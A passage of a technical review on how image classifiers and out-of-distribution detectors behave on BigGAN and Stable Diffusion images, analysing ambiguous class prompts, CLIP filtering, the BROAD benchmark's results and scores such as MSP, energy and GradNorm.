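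The two kinds of ambiguity affect a detection test differently. A portrait of a musician introduces a semantic shift because ImageNet has no class for him, but a picture of the wrong kind of crane does not, because it shows another ImageNet class. The classifier may label the crane correctly and confidently, but the experimenter will count the answer as a mistake.

Adding words to a prompt can create new errors. *Fake it till you make it* describes prompts that included the parent category of each class. For "shih-tzu", WordNet's parent category is "toy dog", and many of the images showed dog-shaped toys. For "boathouse" it is "shed", and the generator produced sheds that did not stand in water.

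Marwood and colleagues estimated how much ambiguous names lower accuracy overall. They generated 50 images for each of the 1,000 names, inspected the 300 names on which a classifier did worst, and clarified 105 whose low accuracy they attributed to ambiguity alone. This raised the accuracy of the classifier trained on real photographs from 68.5% to the 72.2% given above, closing about 30% of the gap to its 80.8% on real photographs. Ambiguity may account for somewhat more of the gap, since they did not clarify names whose images also had other problems.

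Other classes failed even with clarified prompts. Most images for "hammer" showed no coherent object, and those for "nail" showed screws, nuts and bolts. To find out why, Marwood and colleagues checked how often an image's CLIP vector was closer to the prompt for its own class than to the other 999 prompts. This was true of only 14% of real hammer photographs and 16% of generated hammer images, so CLIP's vector for the prompt was poor. For nails, the figures were 58% and 84%, so the generated screws and bolts matched CLIP's vector for "nail" better than photographs of nails did.

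### Plates without food

Even when Stable Diffusion generates the right object, the object's usual form or setting may differ from ImageNet's. For example, ImageNet's "whiskey jug" photographs show clay jars with distinctive labels, a narrower group than the name suggests. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) found a case where such a difference led to a false conclusion about a classifier.

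Vendrow and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a plate in the grass" and gave the images to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The classifier labelled only 2% of them correctly, which suggests that grass makes plates much harder for it to recognise.

They then replaced the word "plate" with an artificial word learned from ImageNet's plate photographs. With this word, accuracy was 90% on plain plates and 75% on plates in grass, so the grass itself lowered accuracy by only 15 percentage points.

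Missing food caused the larger drop. Plates in ImageNet usually hold food, but the plates generated from ordinary prompts were almost always empty, even when the prompt did not mention grass. When Vendrow and colleagues used the learned word to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. Their photographs of real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, confirmed that emptiness was the cause.

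Stable Diffusion's empty plates are a covariate shift from ImageNet, because an empty plate is still a plate. Bing image searches for plates with utensils also returned mostly empty ones, so ImageNet's plates are less typical than Stable Diffusion's, and the difference doesn't come from a flaw in the generator. A detector that flagged the generated plates would be responding to a peculiarity of the classifier's training set.

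### Learning a word from ImageNet

The method behind the artificial word is textual inversion. It adds a new word $S_c$ to the text encoder's vocabulary for class $c$ and searches for the vector $v$ that makes this word most useful for describing the class. The program takes ImageNet photographs of the class, compresses them, adds noise, and adjusts $v$ so that the network estimates the noise as well as possible:

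$$v_c = \arg\min_v \; E\,\big\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta\big(z_t, t, \text{"a photo of a } S_c\text{"}\big)\big\rVert^2$$

Vendrow and colleagues kept all of Stable Diffusion's weights fixed and ran 3,000 optimisation steps for each of the 1,000 classes. They called the resulting set of learned words ImageNet\*. These words fit into ordinary prompts, such as "a photo of a $S_c$ on the beach".

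Each class now has a vector learned from ImageNet photographs, as in BigGAN. The vector can capture that plates hold food or that a class contains one subspecies of wolf, but the network that generates the image was still trained on web images.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) measured how much the learned words help. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to generate 200 images for each of 100 randomly chosen classes, once from the ordinary class names and once from the learned words. The learned words lowered the FID to ImageNet from 33.8 to 27.1 and raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the images from 68% to 74%. A ResNet-50 in the same study reached about 80% on validation photographs of all 1,000 classes, so the generated images probably still differ from ImageNet, although the 100 classes may be easier or harder than average.

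Retraining the whole generator doesn't remove the difference either. Bansal and Grover trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on all of ImageNet's training photographs. A classifier trained only on the generator's images labelled 32.4% of real photographs correctly before this extra training and 38.1% after it. A classifier trained on real photographs labelled 78.4% correctly.

### Style and texture

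Marwood and colleagues describe images made with the default guidance as very well lit, highly saturated and professionally composed. ImageNet's untidy photographs mostly lack this look.

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, tested whether the mismatch lies more in shape or in texture. They trained one kind of classifier on depth maps, which keep the shapes in a picture but remove colour and texture. Another kind could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. They trained each kind separately on generated images and on real photographs, then compared the results on real test images. The gap in results between generated and real training data was consistently smaller for depth maps than for patches. More detailed prompts improved the shapes but hardly helped the texture.

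Generated images differ in style from one generator to another. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 trained to tell apart images from four recent generators, all made from ImageNet-derived prompts, identified the source of every test image. A simple classifier on CLIP's features did worse, but still better than the 25% expected from guessing. A network can evidently find the differences when trained to, but an ImageNet classifier has no such training, and its features may or may not capture them.

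### A generated validation set

Bansal and Grover used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 50,000 images as a counterpart to ImageNet's validation set. They made the prompts by inserting the class names into 80 templates, then tested a range of classifiers on the images. They also ran tests using only the images whose CLIP similarity to "a photo of a [class]" was at least 0.3.

| Classifier | Real | Generated | Real, filtered | Generated, filtered |
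|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101, trained on ImageNet | 79.3% | 55.9% | 90.8% | 73.2% |
| ViT-L, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 88.5% | 66.2% | 94.4% | 82.3% |
| MaxViT-XL, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 88.3% | 68.6% | 94.5% | 79.9% |
| CLIP, trained further on ImageNet | 81.3% | 64.1% | 90.7% | 78.4% |
| CLIP without ImageNet training | 68.3% | 71.9% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained on real and generated images | 80.4% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 97.0% |

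The four classifiers trained only on ImageNet, or trained on it last, lost between 17 and 23 percentage points of accuracy on the unfiltered images. CLIP without ImageNet training did slightly better on them than on photographs. This makes sense because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, so it tends to make images that CLIP associates with the class name.

The drops in accuracy overstate how unusual ordinary Stable Diffusion images are, because much of the change in style is deliberate. The 80 templates include "a sketch of a", "the origami" and "a tattoo of a", along with prompts for blurry or pixelated photos. But templates alone can't explain every low result, and accuracy on BROAD's Stable Diffusion images was even lower, at 47.4%.

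Bansal and Grover also asked 20 people whether images contained the intended class. The average was 0.96 for real photographs and 0.86 for images generated from class names. The survey covered ten classes with one image of each kind, so it gives only a rough idea of how often the generator fails to show the intended class.

The last row of the table shows that a classifier can learn to label these images well, but it doesn't prove that the images show the right objects. If "drake" always produced a musician, a classifier could learn to label the musician a drake. Marwood and colleagues got 98.5% accuracy when they trained and tested on images generated from the unclarified names, even though some of those images showed the wrong meaning.

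### Filtering out images that miss their class

When a generated image shows the wrong object, a classifier's correct answer is counted as an error, which makes a robustness test misleading. In a detection test, when the set mixes unusual-looking plates with objects that aren't plates, the AUROC doesn't show which of the two the detector flagged.

The usual filter removes images whose CLIP vector is too far from the vector of a caption with the class name. Vendrow and colleagues set the threshold for each class so that 80% of real validation photographs would pass, and 92.6% of their plain ImageNet\* images passed. By this measure, the generated images fit their class names better than real photographs do, probably again because the generator uses CLIP. The filter is therefore poor at catching errors that come from CLIP itself, such as the screws and bolts that matched "nail".

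A CLIP filter also removes good images that are hard to classify. In Bansal and Grover's results, filtering raised the ResNeXt-101's accuracy by about 17 points on generated images and by 11.5 points on real photographs. Most of those photographs already had correct labels, so part of the gain on generated images probably also comes from dropping hard cases.

Dünkel and colleagues tested filters against human judgement. Their benchmark gradually adds snow, a cartoon style or other changes to generated images, and strong changes can destroy the object. They first removed every image whose original had a low CLIP score or was misclassified. This applied to 1,034 of 4,000 originals (26%), though some of these may have shown the right object, because classifiers also mislabel good pictures. They then removed easy cases automatically and had two people label each of the roughly 2,700 hard images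 that remained.

On the labelled data, a filter based on CLIP captions removed 90% of the images that no longer showed their class, but also 36% of the good ones, and its overall accuracy was 65%. Dünkel and colleagues combined two caption tests with two tests of how similar the changed image was to its original, using features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They removed an image if it failed at least two of the four tests. This filter removed 88% of the bad images and only 12% of the good ones, with an accuracy of 88%. When people checked 300 images from the finished benchmark, they judged three to be outside their class.

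They kept ImageNet-trained networks out of this final filter because such a network would remove the images that ImageNet classifiers get wrong, and the benchmark would then overstate the classifiers' accuracy.

The better filter is of little use for images generated from text prompts alone. Two of its four tests need an original image that shows the right object, and a picture generated from "a photo of a drake" has no original. That leaves only the caption tests, which share CLIP's errors.

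### Newer generators

Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with later text-to-image models released up to 2025. They generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using the class names as prompts. A ResNet-50 trained on real photographs classified images from newer models more accurately. But classifiers trained on generated images and tested on real photographs mostly did worse when the training images came from newer models.

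| Training images | Release | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |

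The newer images tend to show one clearly visible object in the centre, often against a plain or blurred background. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also measured how many generated images lie close to real ones in CLIP's feature space, and what share of the real images has a generated one nearby. For many of the weaker training sets, the first number was high and the second low, which means the generated images were concentrated in a small part of the real distribution. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL scored low on both, which suggests a broader shift away from ImageNet.

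The crowded sets resemble those from a strongly truncated BigGAN. If classifiers trained on real images are also more confident on them, images from recent generators should be harder for confidence-based detectors to flag than images from early Stable Diffusion. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured accuracy, not OOD scores, so this remains a prediction.

Guidance and distillation explain part of the lost variety. Distillation trains a generator to reproduce in a few steps what a slower one does in many. Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, trained a ResNet-50 on 1,281 images per class from SD-Turbo, a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The classifier labelled 12.7% of ImageNet's real photographs correctly. The figure was 44.1% with images from the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 at a guidance weight of 1, which is close to the best result for BigGAN-deep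 (42.65%), though the training procedures differed.

That result is hard to reconcile with Marwood and colleagues, who found most images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 incoherent at the same weight and got poor classifiers from them. The two studies used different versions, prompts and training procedures, so a guidance weight that suits one set-up may not suit another.

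## BigGAN and Stable Diffusion images tested on the same classifiers

Most studies of classifier accuracy on generated images use a single generator and their own classifiers and prompts, so their results are hard to compare. BROAD, which Guille-Escuret and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, tests images from both BigGAN and Stable Diffusion on the same ResNet-50 and the same ViT, using 17 existing OOD scores.

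Researchers had tested most detectors only on new classes, so the benchmark adds other kinds of OOD images. Its twelve sets include photographs with heavy blur, noise, snow or brightness, photographs with small changes designed to cause errors, and photographs that each show objects from several ImageNet classes. Two of the sets contain generated images, which the paper describes only briefly.

### How BROAD built the two sets

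Each set has 25 images per class. Guille-Escuret and colleagues made one set with a publicly available BigGAN and the other by giving Stable Diffusion 2 the prompt "High quality image of a {class_name}". Many ImageNet classes have several names, such as "backpack", "knapsack", "rucksack" and "haversack" for a single class, and each prompt used one name drawn at random.

*BROAD*, the benchmark's download page on Hugging Face, lists 36,157 photographs from ImageNet's validation set as the in-distribution images. The table shows how often each classifier chose the intended class.

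| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 74.2% | 85.3% |
| BigGAN | 88.6% | 86.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.4% | 55.8% |

The ResNet-50 is 14 percentage points more accurate on BigGAN's images than on photographs, while the ViT is only one point more accurate. The ViT is 11 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 on photographs but slightly less accurate on BigGAN's images. On Stable Diffusion's images, both are 26 to 30 points less accurate than on photographs. A stronger classifier doesn't close that gap, as one would expect if some of the images show something other than the intended class.

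### Confidence on generated images

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) score uses only the classifier's output. With the ResNet-50, its AUROC is 41.4% on BigGAN and 69.8% on Stable Diffusion, so compared with photographs, the classifier tends to be more confident about BigGAN images and less confident about Stable Diffusion images.

Results for the same score on other BROAD sets help to put these numbers in proportion.

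| OOD set | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 AUROC | ViT accuracy | ViT AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 88.6% | 41.4% | 86.3% | 54.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.4% | 69.8% | 55.8% | 74.7% |
| Photographs with extreme brightness | 55.6% | 70.3% | 76.1% | 62.8% |
| Photographs with snow | 15.6% | 87.6% | 56.8% | 77.1% |
| Photographs with random noise | 5.7% | 94.9% | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| iNaturalist (new classes) | – | 88.3% | – | 96.4% |
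| ImageNet-O (new classes) | – | 28.6% | – | 82.3% |

The ResNet-50 detects Stable Diffusion's images about as well as it detects photographs with extreme brightness. BigGAN's images fall below 50%, as do those in ImageNet-O, whose makers chose photographs of new classes that convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 classify with high confidence. The ViT detects the ImageNet-O photographs quite well. An image can therefore be hard for one classifier to detect as out-of-distribution and easier for another, and the BigGAN results show a smaller difference of this kind.

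Accuracy and confidence usually go together, so the AUROC might simply restate the accuracy. Published figures allow a rough check. Guille-Escuret and colleagues report that, with the ResNet-50, MSP gives a misclassified photograph a higher OOD score than a correctly classified one in 86.3% of pairs. If 74.2% of the clean photographs have correct labels, a misclassified photograph outscores a random photograph 76.9% of the time, and a correctly classified one does so 40.6% of the time. A set of real photographs selected to have accuracy $a$ would then have an AUROC of

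$$a \times 40.6\% + (1 - a) \times 76.9\%$$

For BigGAN's accuracy of 88.6%, the formula gives about 45%, and the measured value is 41.4%. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for most of BigGAN's shortfall from 50%. For Stable Diffusion's accuracy, the formula gives about 60%, but the measured value is 69.8%, so the ResNet-50 is less confident on these images than it would be on photographs with the same error rate.

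The same calculation for the ViT gives about 50% for BigGAN and 62% for Stable Diffusion, lower than the measured values of 54.8% and 74.7%. The ViT labels BigGAN's images slightly more accurately than photographs, but with slightly less confidence.

### Averaging the two generators

BROAD's main table reports one figure for synthetic images, the average of the two generators' AUROCs, which is 55.6% for MSP with the ResNet-50. MSP detects one generator's images moderately well but ranks the other's as more normal than photographs, so a reader who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that MSP is weak at detecting generated images in general.

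The separate results in the appendix show how different detectors can have similar averages. The table gives three examples for the ResNet-50. CADet scores an image by comparing the classifier's features for several altered copies of it.

| Score | BigGAN | Stable Diffusion 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.4% | 69.8% | 55.6% |
| CADet | 63.2% | 48.1% | 55.7% |
| Length of the logit vector | 59.7% | 59.2% | 59.5% |

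MSP and CADet have nearly the same average but opposite weaknesses. The ResNet-50 averages for all 17 scores range from 53.3% to 65.6%, although 12 of the scores are below 50% on BigGAN.

The average of the two AUROCs equals the AUROC on an even mixture of BigGAN and Stable Diffusion images, because the two sets are the same size and share the same clean photographs. The even split is a design choice of the benchmark, and other splits give different results. If more than about 70% of the generated images came from BigGAN, MSP with the ResNet-50 would do worse than guessing overall.

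### Whether many methods beat chance

Guille-Escuret and colleagues write that many methods do significantly better than chance on synthetic images, "regardless of the generation methods used". They refer to the appendix, which gives the results for each generator separately, so readers can count how many methods beat chance on each.

| Scores with an AUROC above 50% | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
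| On BigGAN | 5 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| On Stable Diffusion 2 | 16 of 17 | 16 of 17 |
| On both | 4 of 17 | 13 of 17 |

For the ResNet-50, the statement holds only for Stable Diffusion. Four of 17 scores are too few to call "many", and the three combined detectors that the paper proposes also fall below 50% on BigGAN.

The ViT results fit the statement better, but ten of the 13 scores above 50% on BigGAN are between 53% and 58%. Only two scores exceed 60% on both generators.

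Chance variation in the samples can't explain these small departures from 50%. The paper gives no error bars, on the grounds that its evaluations involve no randomness, but the generated images are themselves a random sample. For $m$ generated images and $n$ photographs, a score with no ability to separate them would have an AUROC that varies around 50% with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

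With 25,000 generated images and 36,157 photographs, the standard deviation at chance is 0.24 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because images of the same class resemble each other. If each class counted as only one image, giving 1,000 generated images and 1,000 photographs, the standard deviation would be 1.3 points. A score of 54.8% would still be more than three standard deviations above chance, but one of the five ResNet-50 scores above 50% on BigGAN, 51.2%, would no longer be clearly above chance.

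Even a statistically clear difference can be too small to reveal much about generated images. As a control for another part of the benchmark, Guille-Escuret and colleagues collected 2,000 photographs from COCO, another photograph collection. Each showed an object from one ImageNet class. With the ViT, MSP had an AUROC of 53.2% on these photographs, close to its 54.8% on BigGAN's images. Nine of the 17 ViT scores had a higher AUROC on the COCO photographs than on BigGAN's images. The comparison is rough because the COCO test covers only 17 classes, but it suggests that most of these scores detect BigGAN's images no better than photographs from another source.

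### Truncation and guidance

BigGAN's results depend on truncation, but the BROAD paper, the download page and the README of ServiceNow's *BROAD*, the official code repository, all omit the truncation level. According to the README, most of the time needed to build BROAD goes into downloading ImageNet and COCO. This suggests that the program reuses images that were already generated. If so, rebuilding BROAD would reproduce the images but wouldn't show how they depend on the settings.

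The BigGAN models came from lukemelas's *PyTorch Pretrained GANs*, a public package. Its sample code draws the noise without specifying truncation. The package may share weights with *pytorch pretrained BigGAN*, since both use the same name for a 512-pixel model. The models in *pytorch pretrained BigGAN* support 51 truncation values between 0 and 1, and its sample code, reproduced in QbitAI's *谷歌“史上最强GAN”,现在有了PyTorch预训练版,快来玩* (2019), uses 0.4. These sources don't establish which value BROAD used.

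Truncation makes BigGAN's images easier to recognise, so stronger truncation should push the AUROC of MSP further below 50%, while weaker truncation might bring it back to 50% or above. The AUROC of 41.4% therefore applies to a single truncation setting, which is unknown.

BROAD's documentation doesn't give Stable Diffusion's guidance weight either. Lower guidance makes the images harder to classify, so this setting could also shift the results.

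### Image size and file format

The BigGAN package produces 256-pixel images by default and offers other sizes. Stable Diffusion's standard images are at least 512 pixels wide, so shrinking them to the classifier's input size averages away more noise and fine detail. This step could account for part of the difference between the generators.

File compression is another possible cause. ImageNet's photographs are JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, whereas a generator's output is uncompressed until someone saves it. If BROAD had stored generated images losslessly and photographs as JPEGs, a detector might respond to the difference in format.

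The metadata of *BROAD* make the simplest form of this problem unlikely. Dividing each set's total size by its number of images gives about 9.2 kilobytes per clean photograph, 9.7 per BigGAN image and 11.3 per Stable Diffusion image. An uncompressed 224-by-224-pixel colour image takes about 150 kilobytes, so the images in all three sets appear to be small and heavily compressed. Similar file sizes don't prove that the images were processed identically, however. The photographs had probably been compressed at least once before, and the figures describe the published files, which may differ from those in the original experiment.

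The COCO control photographs also came from a different source, yet with the ResNet-50 all 17 scores had AUROCs between 47% and 59% on them. A change of source alone therefore has a limited effect on the scores and is unlikely to explain MSP's AUROC of 69.8% on Stable Diffusion images.

### Names and wrong objects

The random choice of names probably made the Stable Diffusion set harder to classify. ImageNet's class for the computer accessory has two names, "mouse" and "computer mouse". If a name was drawn separately for each image, about half of the 25 prompts would be for "a mouse", and many of the resulting images would show the animal. A class with only one name can also be ambiguous. ImageNet's "kite" is a bird of prey, but a prompt for a kite is more likely to produce the toy. Guille-Escuret and colleagues mistakenly paired the bird with COCO's toy kites when they matched ImageNet classes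 with COCO classes by name.

Ambiguous class names alone probably don't explain an accuracy of 47.4%, since Marwood and colleagues gained less than 4 points by clarifying the names. Dünkel and colleagues measured 68% with Stable Diffusion 2.0 and ordinary class names, though for only 100 classes and with a more accurate ResNet-50. BROAD's prompt may partly explain its lower accuracy, because it asks for an "image", which could be a drawing or a painting.

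Generated images that show the wrong object can raise the AUROC if the classifier is unsure of them, or lower it if they clearly show another ImageNet class. Reporting the AUROC separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images would have helped separate these effects. The paper does this for corrupted photographs but not for generated images, saying that the test "lacks clear motivation".

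### The clean photographs

BROAD uses 36,157 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, and Hugging Face gives no reason for this number. That is 72.3%, slightly less than the ResNet-50's accuracy of 74.2%. A set limited to photographs that both classifiers label correctly would be about this size. However, the paper also tests how well each score separates misclassified photographs from correctly classified ones. That test requires some misclassified photographs, so it may have used a different set from the out-of-distribution test.

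If BROAD did drop the misclassified photographs, the remaining ones would have higher confidence on average, and generated images would look more unfamiliar by comparison. Filtering would therefore raise the AUROC for both generators, and restoring the dropped photographs would lower it:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = 0.723 \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{kept}} + 0.277 \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{dropped}}$$

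The last term can't be negative. For MSP with the ResNet-50, the AUROC on all 50,000 photographs would therefore be between 29.9% and 41.4% for BigGAN and between 50.5% and 69.8% for Stable Diffusion, so the two generators would still be on opposite sides of 50%. The ViT's result on BigGAN is less certain, because its range of 39.6% to 54.8% includes 50%. Filtering could therefore explain why so many ViT scores are just above 50%. It would also undermine the accuracy comparison above, which relies on the clean set containing the usual share of errors.

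The paper fits the combined detectors to the correctly classified photographs among 45,000 held-out validation photographs. If these 45,000 came from the same 50,000, at least 31,157 of them must also be in the clean set. The overlap would affect detectors fitted to those photographs, but not MSP, which requires no fitting.

### Tests on newer generators

No published study appears to have repeated BROAD's comparison with newer generators. The closest later test measured accuracy on a much simpler task. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) generated 60,000 images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, all released in late 2025. They reduced the images to CIFAR-10's size of 32 by 32 pixels and gave them to 17 classifiers trained on the real photographs.

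All 17 classifiers were less accurate on the generated images. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 84.7% for a ResNet-50, from 95.0% to 92.8% for a ViT, and from 98.8% to 96.9% for the best classifier, the Swin-Base transformer. It fell by 7 to 9 percentage points for the seven classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10, but by only about 2 to 4 for nine of the ten pretrained on larger datasets.

In BROAD, by contrast, the ViT lost even more accuracy on Stable Diffusion's images than the ResNet-50 did. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Khan and colleagues named a subtype of each class, described the scene and asked for a photorealistic picture, and classes as broad as "dog" or "truck" are hard to misunderstand. Shrinking the images to 32 pixels also removes much of the texture that could reveal them as generated. Khan and colleagues report no OOD scores for these classifiers, so their results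 don't show whether MSP would flag the images.

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, tested OOD detection on Stable Diffusion images, but without an ImageNet classifier. Their method takes features from CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN, which were all trained without class labels. It then measures in four ways how closely a set of real reference photographs surrounds each new image. One measure is whether the image is closer to some reference photograph than that photograph's $k$-th nearest neighbour is. A statistical model learns which values are typical of real photographs and flags images with unusual ones. Ganguly and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on both generated images and standard OOD benchmarks. Features from these networks may capture differences that an ImageNet classifier ignores, so good detection with them doesn't mean that the same images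 would be out-of-distribution for a ResNet-50.

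## Detection from the classifier's outputs and gradients

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is one of the detectors that use a classifier's logits, its last layer or a gradient. With BROAD's ResNet-50, MSP and most of the others flag Stable Diffusion's images but not BigGAN's. GradNorm is the clearest exception on BigGAN, probably because its score also depends on the size of the features.

### Scores from the logits

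As a formula, the MSP score is

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$$

The maximum logit and the energy keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards:

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k z_k \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The maximum logit score and the energy score both rely on familiar images producing large logits. The largest logit usually dominates the sum of exponentials in the energy score, so the two scores tend to rank images almost identically.

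Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score and showed how it relates to MSP:

$$\ln \max_k p(k \mid x) = \max_k z_k + s_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

A familiar image tends to have a high top logit and a low energy, so the two terms partly cancel in the log of the top probability. In one example, a classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a photograph from its own data and 0.99 to a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, a much clearer difference.

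Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of in-distribution images because it raises the logit of the correct class. But the same training step lowers the other logits by an equal total amount. The loss also depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't directly set the overall level of the logits, which the energy score relies on. In practice, in-distribution images tend to have larger logits, but generated images may not follow this pattern.

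### The size of a gradient

GradNorm, from Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, uses a gradient as the score. It asks how strongly the last layer's weights would begin to change if someone trained the classifier to give all $K$ classes the same probability for this image. For the weights of class $k$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{KL}(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial w_k} = \Big(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\, h$$

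where $u$ is the uniform distribution, $p$ the prediction and $h$ the feature vector. Every entry of the gradient is one feature times one probability difference, so the sum of their absolute values splits into two factors:

$$s_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = -\,U \cdot D, \qquad U = \sum_i |h_i|, \qquad D = \sum_k \Big|p_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big|$$

$U$ is the L1 norm of the features, and $D$ is the distance of the prediction from the uniform distribution. Huang and colleagues expect the product to be large for familiar images, which is why the score has a minus sign.

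The factorisation also removes the need to compute the gradient, since an ordinary forward pass yields both $h$ and $p$. In BROAD, GradNorm took 3.9 times as long as plain classification with the ResNet-50. Multiplying $U$ by $D$ directly would avoid nearly all of the extra time.

### A clean goldfish and a cluttered one

An invented classifier shows how these scores can disagree. It has three classes (goldfish, spaniel and plate) and four features, which respond to orange scales, fur, round rims and plants. The first three features are the logits, and the plant feature doesn't affect them.

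A generated image shows one goldfish against a plain background, while a photograph shows a goldfish in a round bowl among water plants, with a dog behind it.

| | Generated image | Photograph | More familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 3 | |
| Logits | 5, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 2 | |
| Probability of goldfish | 98.7% | 66.5% | |
| MSP score | 0.013 | 0.335 | Generated image |
| Maximum logit score | −5 | −4 | Generated image |
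| Energy score | −5.01 | −4.41 | Generated image |
| $U$ | 5 | 12 | |
| $D$ | 1.31 | 0.66 | |
| GradNorm score | −6.53 | −7.97 | Photograph |

The classifier labels both pictures correctly. The first three scores rank the generated image as more normal because nothing in it competes with the goldfish. GradNorm ranks the photograph as more normal because the photograph activates more features, including one irrelevant to its class, and the resulting larger $U$ outweighs its smaller $D$.

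GradNorm's result depends on how cluttered the photograph is. Without the plants, the photograph would have a $U$ of 9 and a GradNorm score of −5.97, and GradNorm's result would match the others.

### Changing the input, the features or the weights

ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced, modifies MSP in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, written $p_T$, and it first shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes the predicted class $\hat y$ more probable:

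$$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ln p_T(\hat y \mid x)\big), \qquad s_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p_T(k \mid \tilde x)$$

The shift helps if it raises the top probability more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used the default settings, $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ and $T = 1000$, which come from tuning on new classes. At such a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the top logit and the average logit. In the goldfish example, that gap is 3.33 for the generated image and 1 for the photograph, so without the pixel shift ODIN would also give the generated image a higher score.

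Three further methods alter the last layer's calculation and then usually compute the energy score. ReAct caps every feature at a fixed value $b$, on the theory that unfamiliar images often trigger a few abnormally strong features:

$$\tilde h_i = \min(h_i, b)$$

ASH keeps only the strongest features of each image. With $P$ as a chosen percentile of that image's own features, it sets

$$\tilde h_i = h_i \ \text{ if } h_i > P, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

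ASH-P is the plain version. ASH-B replaces all the remaining features with their average, and ASH-S multiplies them by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all features divided by the sum of the remaining ones.

DICE removes weights instead of features. It keeps the weights that contribute most to the logits on in-distribution images and sets the rest to zero:

$$\tilde z_k = \sum_i m_{ki}\, w_{ki}\, h_i + b_k, \qquad m_{ki} \in \{0, 1\}$$

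The aim is to remove many small contributions that act as noise.

### Results on the two generators

The table gives the AUROC that Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured for each score. The columns for new classes average three sets of photographs.

| Score | ResNet-50: BigGAN | ResNet-50: Stable Diffusion 2 | ResNet-50: new classes | ViT: BigGAN | ViT: Stable Diffusion 2 | ViT: new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
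| MSP | 41.4% | 69.8% | 67.3% | 54.8% | 74.7% | 90.6% |
| Maximum logit | 42.1% | 73.2% | 73.7% | 54.9% | 77.3% | 95.3% |
| Energy | 42.4% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 54.8% | 77.0% | 95.5% |
| ODIN | 44.5% | 78.5% | 73.6% | 49.2% | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| ReAct | 34.8% | 73.6% | 79.7% | 55.0% | 77.1% | 95.5% |
| ASH | 42.7% | 73.2% | 73.9% | 54.8% | 77.0% | 95.5% |
| DICE | 51.2% | 67.6% | 74.5% | 86.3% | 69.4% | 55.7% |
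| GradNorm | 75.7% | 55.5% | 75.5% | 73.8% | 70.6% | 90.9% |

With the ResNet-50, the first six scores are all below 50% on BigGAN. Replacing MSP with energy adds about three percentage points on Stable Diffusion but only one on BigGAN, so keeping the overall level of the logits, which MSP discards, doesn't solve the problem. DOCTOR, which uses the squares of all the class probabilities, gives almost the same results as MSP.

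ReAct is the best of these scores on new classes with the ResNet-50 and the worst on BigGAN. In the goldfish example, it would help detect the generated image. Capping features at 4 raises that image's energy from −5.01 to −4.04 and leaves the photograph's at −4.41, so the generated image would now look less familiar than the photograph. The confident predictions on actual BigGAN images evidently don't come from a few exceptionally strong features. The fall from 42.4% to 34.8% suggests that the cap reduces the logits of photographs more than those of BigGAN's images.

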